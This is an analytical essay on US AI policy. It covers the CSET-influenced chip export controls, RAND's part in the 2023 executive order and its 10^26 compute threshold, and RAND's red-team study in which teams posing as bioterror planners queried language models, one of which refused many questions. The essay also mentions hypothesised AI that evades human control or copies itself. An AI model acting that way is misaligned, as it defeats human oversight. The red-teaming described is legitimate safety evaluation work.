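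On chips, the rule was nearly the opposite of what CSET had published. Matheny, Flynn and Khan had all advised against broad chip controls. According to WIRED, some officials concluded in 2021 that keeping China dependent was no longer enough, because Chinese companies could buy the best American chips and train powerful models with them.

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an early analysis of the rule, suggests another reason. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centers, but shell companies kept buying the chips for them. CSIS concluded that a ban on some Chinese buyers does not work if others can resell to them. Matheny's example appears to be the same crackdown, though the lesson he drew was that chip bans teach China to make chips. If CSIS is right, Khan's distinction between civilian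 and military buyers was never practical.

The October 2022 rule was consistent with Flynn's point about order. In September, Commerce had told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their top chips to China, and critics objected that Chinese chip designers would take over the two companies' customers. CSIS thought the criticism was sound but incomplete, because the October rule also restricted the software, tools and parts that those designers and their manufacturers would need.

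The chip restriction was fairly narrow. According to CSIS, a chip needed a license only if it could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Requiring both was meant to cover chips for large data centers but not those for game consoles.

### Would it have happened without CSET?

Much of the policy already existed. In 2018, before CSET opened, the first Trump administration began pressing the Dutch government to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). In 2019 the Dutch declined to renew ASML's license, and the United States put the Chinese technology company Huawei on its Entity List, which barred American suppliers from selling to it without a special license. In 2020 the administration extended the ban to chips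 that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, and added SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to the list.

CSET also learned from the government. Khan's 2021 report cites the 2020 Huawei rule as proof that the United States could control chips made abroad, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had obeyed it. His 2019 report notes that the government already required licenses for lithography machines but often granted them. CSET's main contribution on chipmaking tools was therefore to argue that the government should refuse the licenses and persuade allies to do the same.

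In *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), a transcript from the Center for a New American Security, Estevez described the rule as ordinary work for his bureau and part of a review of China policy that he had announced to Congress that July. The review was real, though an agency head has reason to call a new rule his agency's own work. Estevez later told WIRED that the White House had wanted to restrict more items than his department did.

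Some former officials told WIRED that they had worried less about AI than about reports that a Chinese company had used American software to design chips for a supercomputer that helped develop hypersonic missiles. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also recommended controls on chipmaking tools, but this is weak evidence that the idea would have spread without CSET, because Matheny served on the commission.

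The United States would probably have restricted more chipmaking tools even without CSET. People who came from CSET probably made more difference to the near-total ban on advanced AI chips, which they pushed for before ChatGPT existed, when few politicians thought computing power could decide which country led in AI. Without them, a similar ban might well have followed in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the case for it more obvious, but China would have had more time to buy chips.

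If this is right, CSET's research had an instrumental use in policy on tools and a conceptual use in policy on chips. Officials took from it the idea that computing power was a point of leverage, then used that leverage in a way the reports had advised against. Several of WIRED's sources gave much of the credit to Chhabra's skill and determination inside the government. Former officials may exaggerate what they and their friends achieved, but the breakfast with Estevez and the public record of the group's jobs support the main story.

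### The conflict-of-interest charge

The Washington Examiner reported in April 2026 that Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding at the time. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was a major investor in the AI company Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls.

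Some critics said that a donor's employees had entered the government and helped the donor's investment, a complaint similar to one Senator Ted Cruz had made about lent staff in 2024. Buchanan replied that he had taken leave from his professorship, "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules", and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

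Matheny recommended controls on chipmaking tools two years before Anthropic first raised money, so the investment cannot explain CSET's original position. The government also reimbursed Buchanan's pay, and the Examiner did not report that he or Matheny owned any part of Anthropic. The ban on chips would be an odd way to favor one small company, because it benefits every American AI developer that competes with Chinese ones.

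A milder version of the complaint is more convincing. Donors often fund people who already agree with them, as the Examiner itself noted. Moskovitz's foundation was worried about advanced AI and paid for a center whose staff took AI's power seriously, and several of them then made policy. The donor's views gained influence without anyone having to give an order, while other people with equally good arguments about China didn't have a $97 million center to work in. Chhabra's current job leading national security policy at Anthropic will not reassure the critics, though it doesn't show that he acted improperly in office.

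In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

The Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which came much later than the October 2022 chip export controls, and left most of the earlier controls in place. The Examiner also wrote that the administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". Readers could easily take this to mean the October 2022 controls, which the article had just described as one of Buchanan's main achievements.

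### How the rules changed up to November 2026

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by designing chips for China that were just as fast at calculation but exchanged data at speeds slightly below the limit. In October 2023 Commerce dropped the data-exchange test and based the restriction on processing power, in total and per square millimeter of silicon. Gregory Allen, who wrote CSIS's early analysis, told The Wire China that the per-millimeter measure was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of one big one. The new rules also blocked Dutch sales of some immersion machines. Commerce tightened the controls again in December 2024.

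In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses for AI chips in most of the world, exempting only 18 close allies, according to *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. *'Nvidia has done just fine'* (Combs 2025) reports that Buchanan defended limits of this kind that April, arguing that if computing power is so important and America's advantage in it so great, the country should be careful where it sends its chips. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that year.

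The administration's policy toward China then changed several times. In April 2025 it banned sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules. It reversed the ban in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly lobbied the president. In August it began issuing licenses on the condition that Nvidia give the government 15 percent of the revenue. It later allowed sales of more advanced chips. CSET's alumni had left office, and Huang now had more influence on chip policy than any think tank.

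Some members of Congress wanted stricter rules. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips abroad. David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI adviser, urged senators to drop it from the annual defense bill, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025).

In June 2026 the government applied export controls to AI models themselves. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed them on Anthropic, which took down its Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic had released newer versions by November. Matheny had warned in 2019 that controls on AI software would be hard to define and would damage relations with AI companies. Naming a single company avoids having to define the software but probably does more damage to relations.

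Khan's proposal on cloud computing took much longer to become policy. He warned in 2021 that Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in foreign data centers without importing them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Did the controls work?

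The controls seem to have limited China's chip production more than anything else. AI Frontiers' July 2025 assessment cited congressional testimony that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. By comparison, China legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips in 2024. AI Frontiers estimated that without the controls, SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC.

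That estimate assumes SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and then bought many more. The largest success therefore came mostly from a restriction that began before CSET's researchers entered the government. That success still supports their theory that tools were the best place to apply pressure.

The 2022 rule had a less certain effect on factories that already had their tools. SMIC could make 7-nanometer chips by July 2022, before the rule, and in 2023 it made the processor for a new Huawei phone. Officials had expected the factory to shut down or shrink without American spare parts and maintenance. Allen told The Wire China that SMIC's progress challenged this assumption. Khan had raised the same possibility in 2021 but called it speculative.

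His forecast about lithography has held up so far, with about three years left to run. In 2025 data, CSET found that lithography remained one of China's weakest areas. It also found that Chinese companies were steadily gaining market share in other chipmaking tools, including those that deposit and etch material, which gives CSET reason to doubt how long the controls will last. Khan's forecast of a 90-nanometer limit remains untested, since China kept the foreign tools it had and went on buying others.

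The controls may have sped up China's effort to make its own equipment, but they did not start it, as critics claim they did. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* dates the turning point to April 2018, when the United States cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. By 2019, according to Allen, one Chinese memory-chip maker had 800 people working full time on replacing American suppliers.

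Chinese companies also got around the chip limits by stockpiling chips, buying the versions Nvidia had designed for China, renting computing abroad and smuggling. AI Frontiers reports that a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC before it lost access in 2024, ten times Huawei's expected output for 2025. CSET researchers have since compared ways to check where exported chips end up. They favor electronic location checks, in which a chip responds to signals from known places, combined with a small number of physical inspections. ITIF opposes requiring such features because foreign customers might suspect a back door.

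The controls had much less effect on the quality of Chinese models. AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed the models' improvement, although a chip shortage may have made them harder to offer to large numbers of users. DeepSeek, the Chinese company usually cited as evidence that the controls failed, is a poor test of a strict ban. It trained one model on chips reportedly stockpiled before October 2022, and its better-known R1 on chips that remained legal until October 2023, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money.

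Chinese models might also have been even better without the controls. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* argues that the first cluster of a million AI chips might otherwise have been in China. This is plausible given how many chips Chinese companies wanted to buy, but nobody can check it.

The evidence on how the controls affected American companies is mixed. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the limits on the H20, according to ITIF (2025). CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared 30 chip companies' research spending in the two years before and after the 2022 controls. Spending rose 68 percent at the companies the controls affected and 27 percent at the others. This doesn't show that the controls were harmless, because the affected companies sold to AI data centers, where demand was booming, and might have spent even more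 with Chinese revenue.

Toolmakers may have more to fear from the controls. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, also from CSIS, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue that the American controls led Chinese factories to replace American machines with Chinese and other foreign ones. Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker with an interest in that conclusion, helped pay for the report. But Khan, whom the industry was not paying, had already given a similar warning about the United States acting alone. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to parallel controls in January 2023, three months after the American rule.

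Allen and ITIF disagree most about whether selling chips to China helps the United States. ITIF wants to allow more sales, after a delay of six or twelve months, and ban only those to listed organizations that threaten national security. The revenue would pay for American research, and Chinese chipmakers would find it harder to win customers. This is close to what Khan recommended in 2021. Allen told The Wire China that selling nearly everything and selling almost nothing were both coherent policies. He thought the worst choice was to alarm China while still selling it what it needed to become independent, and that American policy had often done this.

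The shortage of AI chips strengthens the case against selling them to China. CNAS (2026) argued in May that manufacturers could not keep up with demand, so each chip sold to China was one fewer for American companies and their allies. As long as the shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell elsewhere much of what it does not sell to China, which weakens ITIF's argument about lost revenue. That argument would regain strength if demand fell.

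### Slowing China and reducing AI risk

The stated reasons for the 2022 rule were nuclear weapons, missiles, military planning and surveillance. The rule did not mention AI accidents or loss of control over AI. However, WIRED reports that some of the officials behind it feared AI that could improve itself, or that could match people in every field, and did not want China to develop it first.

Slowing China's AI reduces risk directly if it keeps dangerous capabilities from the Chinese military or from careless developers. It could also help indirectly, because American companies with a larger lead would have more time to test their models. But the controls do not require more testing, and a company can just as easily use the time to extend its lead. A government that believes the first country to build very powerful AI will dominate the others also has a reason to hurry. The controls do not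 address the risks from American models.

The export controls may have made some risks worse. Khan warned in 2019 that such controls could raise tensions with China and invite retaliation, which would make any agreement on AI safety harder to reach. A near-total ban also gives up some of the leverage he wanted to keep, since the United States can't attach safety conditions to chips it refuses to sell.

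AI Frontiers, CSIS and ITIF judged the controls mainly by their effects on chips, models and companies. None of them measured whether an American developer had used its lead to be more careful. Until someone measures that, the controls are better described as a national security policy that might reduce AI risk than as a safety policy.

CSET did propose something closer to a safety policy. Khan suggested in a short passage of his 2021 report that sellers report who was buying advanced AI chips in countries of concern, and how many chips they bought. The United States and its allies could then cut off anyone they found developing AI unsafely. This would have required the United States to keep selling the chips and to have some way of recognizing unsafe development.

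## RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 put safety duties on American AI developers, which the chip export controls had not done. RAND helped write the order. Matheny, who founded Georgetown's security center, was RAND's chief executive by then. RAND and its critics disagree about how large a role RAND played.

### RAND's reputation

RAND began at the end of the Second World War as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. It manages four federally funded research and development centers for national and homeland security, according to *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). The government relies on such centers for research that agencies can't easily do themselves.

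RAND calls itself nonpartisan, and think tanks on the left and the right both cite it. Donors value this reputation too. In 2014 Vermont's legislature ordered a report on legalizing marijuana, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* explains why it gave RAND $103,000 to work on the report. Vermont would have produced a report anyway, but Open Philanthropy expected a better one with RAND's involvement. It thought RAND's rates were fairly high but considered the organization well respected.

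### Six recommendations and the order

Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. He had worked on technology and national security at the White House, and before that at the intelligence community's research agency, which Matheny once directed. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023), the other two witnesses came from CSIS and Georgetown's security center, so the subcommittee heard only from think tanks.

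The comparison below sets Alstott's six recommendations beside section 4 of Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023).

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order |
| --- | --- |
| Owners of large computing clusters, such as those with over 10,000 advanced chips, must report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations on them | Owners must report each cluster's location and computing power; Commerce must propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers |
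| Developers must protect powerful models from theft and leaks, perhaps above 10^26 operations | Developers must report their security measures, above 10^26 operations |
| Independent assessors must review these models before and during training and before release, and unsafe models could be held back | Developers must report the results of their own safety tests |
| Companies and government get a safe harbor for sharing safety problems | No safe harbor |
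| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, must know their customers | A federal framework encourages sellers to screen customers |
| Sellers must screen DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The framework encourages screening but the order sets no length; federally funded researchers must buy from sellers that follow it |

The order addressed five of Alstott's six subjects but weakened most of his proposals. He compared his third recommendation to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, in which the government can stop a launch. Under the order, a company with alarming test results had to report them, but it could still release the model.

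### A safety rule based on a defense law

The White House's choice of law probably explains much of this difference. The White House relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply the national defense. One section of the act lets the government collect information by demanding reports and inspecting records, including for studies of what industry can produce. A license for AI models would probably have needed a new law from Congress. Alstott's testimony does not mention the act, so it provides no evidence that the legal basis was RAND's idea.

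The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to copy the model), and explain how they protected the weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people look for a model's flaws. Until the government issued testing guidance, the reports had to cover tests related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and models that could copy themselves.

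Commerce gave this duty to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs the chip export controls. The bureau justified it on military grounds in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). It argued that manufacturers were building AI into aircraft, missile launchers and radar, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable, whether attackers could disable them, and what adversaries might do with them. The argument is reasonable, but it made the main federal duty on AI safety legally a survey of the defense industry.

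### Where the 10^26 threshold came from

The compute threshold of 10^26 operations is the most specific detail that the testimony and the order share. The operations are all the additions and multiplications a computer does while training a model. The best chips of 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. Running at 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 such chips would need about 290 days to reach the threshold.

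ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press story from September 2024, wrongly described the figure as operations per second. The mistake is easy to make because the order had a separate threshold for computing clusters, 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 of the same chips, ten times as many as in Alstott's example. The order also set a limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, which Alstott had not proposed, so the White House did not simply copy its numbers from his testimony.

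Alstott offered 10^26 as a possible threshold, saying only that it was several times more than anyone had used before. The order gave no explanation for the number and treated it as provisional until Commerce chose its own. Neither document names a source. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that various scholars and AI companies have supported thresholds of this kind, so Alstott and the White House may both have taken the number from a wider discussion. If RAND was already drafting text for the White House in September, either one could also have given the number to the other before Alstott said it in public.

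Such a high threshold had the advantage of sparing small companies. In September 2024, the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". Scott Wiener, the state senator behind a California bill that used the same number, defended it by saying that it excluded many models that tests had already shown to be incapable of critical harm.

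Critics called the number arbitrary. Sara Hooker, who led the research nonprofit of the AI company Cohere, said there was "no clear scientific support" for using computation to measure risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said in 2024 that the measure was already becoming obsolete because developers were getting more out of smaller models. Alstott's own testimony partly supports this objection, because he listed more efficient algorithms among the causes of AI's rapid progress. If developers need less computation each year to build dangerous models, a fixed threshold will miss more of them.

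Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute conceded that the thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but thought computation was the best measure available. One practical advantage over testing is that a company can estimate computation before training starts. The threshold of 10^26 operations is therefore a sensible trigger for asking questions, which is mostly how the order used it, but it is poor evidence that a model is dangerous.

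### The dispute over RAND's part

In a September 13, 2024 letter to Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out competing accounts of RAND's role in the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Politico had reported in December 2023 that Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. According to Cruz, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order.

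These accounts conflict less than the argument over them suggests, because a recommendation can be submitted as draft text, and even a substantial draft can be followed by many others. The disagreement is about how much of RAND's wording survived, and settling it would require the drafts, which do not appear to be public. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) claimed that RAND's help included drafting the final documents. That goes further than the Politico reporting Cruz quoted, and DailyAI gave no separate evidence for it.

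Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its role in the order, name everyone there who had advised the government on it, and list its federal funding for work on AI or misinformation. He argued that the order protected established AI companies and would let the government control speech. He also noted that RAND had held federal contracts to study misinformation.

Some of the letter is wrong or exaggerated. Cruz wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, but the order left out the safe harbor and independent assessment. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. It was a separate foundation, though its main donor had invested in Anthropic. The reporting duty also did not regulate what companies' models could say.

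Still, RAND clearly had some influence. Its proposals came before the order, one unusual number appears in both, and RAND acknowledged contributing. Alstott and Matheny had also both recently worked at the White House, and Matheny had brought Buchanan there. The White House would probably have issued an order without RAND, and quite possibly one with a reporting duty, because many people already favored compute thresholds. RAND more likely affected the order's details and its attention to synthetic DNA.

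### The grants and the Anthropic trust

Open Philanthropy made two gifts to RAND in 2023 as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, both for Matheny to spend at his discretion. The first was $5.5 million in April, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023), published by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Matheny chose to spend it on a training program in technology policy and a research fund. The second was $10.5 million in October. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists the same two uses, along with RAND's graduate school and a new center for research on China.

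Together these make up the $16 million that Cruz cited. An undated page from Good Ventures records another $14 million for biosecurity. The gifts continued after Cruz's letter. RAND received $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025). Another $6 million went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which Alstott directed at the time of his testimony, according to Cruz.

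Matheny was also one of the five initial members of a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. The company announced their names on September 19, 2023, the day Alstott testified, but did not say in the announcement when Matheny joined. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the members as having no financial interest in the company. They can choose and remove some of its directors, and Anthropic expected that they would eventually choose a majority.

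Matheny stepped down from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in the discussion under Stein-Perlman (2024), *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Cruz's letter was about nine months out of date when it described him as a current member, but he held the seat when Biden signed the order. Stein-Perlman argues that stockholders may be able to overrule the trust, so the seat may have carried less power than its description suggests.

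Cruz did not mention another connection. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended both of the 2023 gifts for Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

### A donor's agenda or a research body doing its job

The critics think a donor's agenda reached the White House under RAND's name, which officials trusted. Open Philanthropy worried about catastrophic risks from AI and gave millions of dollars to RAND's chief executive, and months later a federal order required reports on those same risks. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new AI policy groups with similar backing. Most had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and treats an AI catastrophe as a priority. DailyAI reported a related criticism, that this focus draws attention away from existing harms such as racial bias. That may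 be true of RAND's contribution, but not of the whole order, which also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

RAND's defenders say that it did what the government has paid it to do since the 1940s. Its spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday told Politico, as quoted by DailyAI, that RAND conducts research and shares it with policymakers. The White House had few AI specialists and needed text quickly, and Alstott knew the subject and how the White House worked. Officials also kept control of the result, since they rejected or weakened most of his public recommendations.

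There is little evidence that the money changed anyone's views. Open Philanthropy explained the April gift by praising Matheny's earlier work at Georgetown, in intelligence and at the White House, so it already knew the opinions of the person it was backing. RAND also depended on the foundation much less than Georgetown's center did, because most of RAND's income comes from government contracts. On whether the order favored Anthropic, the reporting duty applied to the company and exempted nearly all of its smaller competitors. Alstott's proposal for independent reviews might have helped large companies more, since they could best withstand the delay, but the order did not adopt it.

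The secrecy is harder to defend. RAND reviews its research publications for quality and discloses who paid for them. Alstott's testimony carried a note that it was not a research publication, and a private draft for the White House would not be one either. The testimony contains no original study and cites only earlier testimony by Matheny, so RAND supplied something closer to expert judgment than to research. The judgment may have been good, but RAND's reputation rests on work that goes through its review process.

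Commerce handled its reporting rule more openly a year later, publishing the text and giving everyone a month to comment. The Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended that Commerce make companies disclose unforeseen behavior by their models within a week, and anyone can compare that request with the rule. If the White House had published a list of the outside groups that sent it text for the order, much of the argument about RAND would have been unnecessary.

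### Whether the reports helped, and what lasted

Commerce sent a mandatory survey to AI developers on January 26, 2024. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). A rule Commerce proposed that September would have replaced the survey with quarterly reports. Companies would have disclosed any training run above the threshold planned for the next six months, then had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions.

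The Commerce Department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, so the reporting requirement produced a survey but no regular reports.

No public evidence shows that the survey improved oversight. The Defense Production Act keeps companies' answers confidential, and the government has not published a summary or described a decision that depended on them. Eight months after the survey, the bureau still put the number of companies above the thresholds at between zero and 15. The bureau may have kept the range vague to protect confidential answers, but the public probably learned little from it. The survey could still have been useful inside the government, for example by telling officials which companies to call in an emergency. An inspector general with access to the answers could check whether it was.

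After Trump revoked the order, the government again relied on AI companies' goodwill. In November 2025, CNAS (2025) described the companies' commitments to share information with the government as voluntary and warned that expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a few companies. In May 2026, Trump backed off signing his own AI order after lobbying by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, according to Kahn (2026).

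Two states later put the threshold into law. Wiener's 2024 bill in California covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but in September 2025 he signed a narrower law, also by Wiener, that kept the 10^26 figure. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same number. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25. The state laws do more than the federal survey did, because they make some of the information public. They probably also apply to more models, since companies have kept increasing the computation they use for training.

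## RAND's study of AI and biological weapons

RAND's advice on the executive order was mostly expert judgment. In the same months, RAND was running an experiment on one of the dangers the order named, that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The experiment is a better basis for judging RAND's research than the order is, because RAND used a comparison group and published the results.

### The interim report

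RAND published an interim report on October 16, 2023, two weeks before Biden signed the order. It described the experiment and included examples of language models' responses to researchers who were pretending to plan an attack. According to Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, which reproduces RAND's web page, the responses contained no explicit instructions for making a weapon but did include guidance that could help someone plan an attack. RAND left the practical effect of that guidance to future research.

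RAND's newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), added that it "remains to be seen" whether the models were a new threat, given how much harmful information was already online. The caveat mattered because a model that only repeats published information can produce an alarming conversation without making an attack more likely, and the interim report had not yet compared people who had a model with people who did not.

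Some press coverage was more dramatic. Fast Company Middle East wrote that the report "might be the most disturbing of all" the warnings about AI. It acknowledged that AI alone was unlikely to provide step-by-step instructions, but suggested that filling gaps in an attacker's knowledge could be enough.

### How RAND compared the teams

RAND published the full results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). The study had 12 main teams of three researchers, each playing a malicious group in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and one of two language models. RAND assigned the teams at random. Most were meant to include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models, so the study mainly tested whether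 a model helps people who already have some expertise. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks on their team's plan.

Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the written plans from 1, for a plan with catastrophic flaws, to 9, for a flawless one. They scored the plans separately, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and scored them again. The overall score was the square root of the product of the biology and security scores, a sensible formula because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails. A plan with a 3 on each scored 3, while one with a 5 and a 1 scored 2.2.

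Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. Teams with one model did slightly better than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other did slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. No team produced a plan that the experts considered workable.

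### How much the null result could show

Twelve teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, but would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22 points. Their published scores imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the models' effect on the plans of about −1.2 to +0.8 points. An improvement of 0.8 points would be large when the average score is 3.5.

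Differences between teams seemed to matter more than the models did. RAND formed three extra teams, all with access to a model. One was very experienced with language models but not with biology or military operations. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams, but only four experts reviewed it, and it did not go through the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND attributed the team's success to careful reading of scientific papers, not to the model. The other two extra teams had little experience with either biology or language models, and even with access to a 2023 model, their plans scored lowest and third lowest.

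One model also refused many detailed questions, so the study partly measured its safeguards. A model without them might have helped more. RAND did not name either model, so that individual examples would not mislead readers about a particular product. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that withholding the names kept other researchers from comparing results by model.

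Walsh also thought RAND had overstated its conclusion, since the study tested planning but not laboratory work. This is a fair criticism of how RAND publicized the study. RAND's newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) said the results suggested that current models "do not increase the operational risk" of an attack by a nonstate group. The report itself was more careful, stating that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". A busy congressional aide would probably have read only the newsletter.

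OpenAI published a similar study at about the same time. OpenAI asked individuals to find the information needed for one scenario, and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh reports that critics objected to a statistical correction in the analysis, because the effect would have been significant without it. The two null results were therefore less reassuring to officials than they might have seemed.

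RAND still deserves credit for publishing its result. If it had only been serving Open Philanthropy's agenda, it could have let the alarming interim report stand. RAND was less open about its funding, which it attributed in the report to "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" without naming the supporters.

### The House Science Committee's letter

On December 14, 2023, between the two RAND reports, three Republican and three Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST, the federal standards agency. Biden's order had given NIST much of the government's work on AI safety, and the agency planned to fund outside research. According to a press release from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), the leaders wrote that findings in the field "are often self-referential"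 and lack the quality that comes from revision after expert criticism, and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions.

A footnote cited the interim RAND report as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023). The article also reports that on November 2, NIST told committee staff it intended to fund two outside groups, apparently without an open competition. Two unnamed people in the field identified RAND as one of the groups. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on November 17 or at a briefing for congressional staff on December 11. After the letter, NIST said it was considering a competitive process and had made no decisions.

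Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that the committee also asked NIST for a briefing and an explanation of how it would choose whom to fund. The request was reasonable whatever the quality of RAND's work. The members were not hostile to RAND in general, since its chief executive had testified before the committee that June (Matheny, 2023, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*).

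RAND replied that the committee had misrepresented the report. A spokesperson said the report had gone through the same quality checks as every other RAND report, including peer review, according to a later version of the article, *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023).

Both sides may have been right, because they meant different things by peer review. A journal chooses reviewers who are independent of the authors and can reject the paper, while RAND chooses its own reviewers. The January report lists four people who reviewed it or gave detailed feedback, including a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon and a professor at Georgetown. Three of the four held positions at RAND, as staff or adjuncts, so they weren't independent in the way the committee wanted, though they may have been demanding readers.

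The only source Alstott cited in his September testimony was earlier testimony by Matheny, which also gives some support to the charge that the field was self-referential. However, a journal's reviewers would not necessarily have solved the interim report's main problem, which was that it lacked a comparison. RAND was already carrying out that comparison and published it the following month.

Both RAND and its critics then used the letter to support their arguments. Mouton and colleagues cited the committee's press release to show why better testing methods were needed. Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) cited the letter to support its claim that AI safety methods "lack scientific validity". That claim was stronger than the press release's complaints about weak review and disagreement over definitions.

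### What later studies found

RAND researchers expressed more concern in later publications. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* article with RAND co-authors, described tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory of whether GPT-4o could help people with laboratory work. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* that researchers had done much to evaluate the danger but too little to develop practical ways of reducing it.

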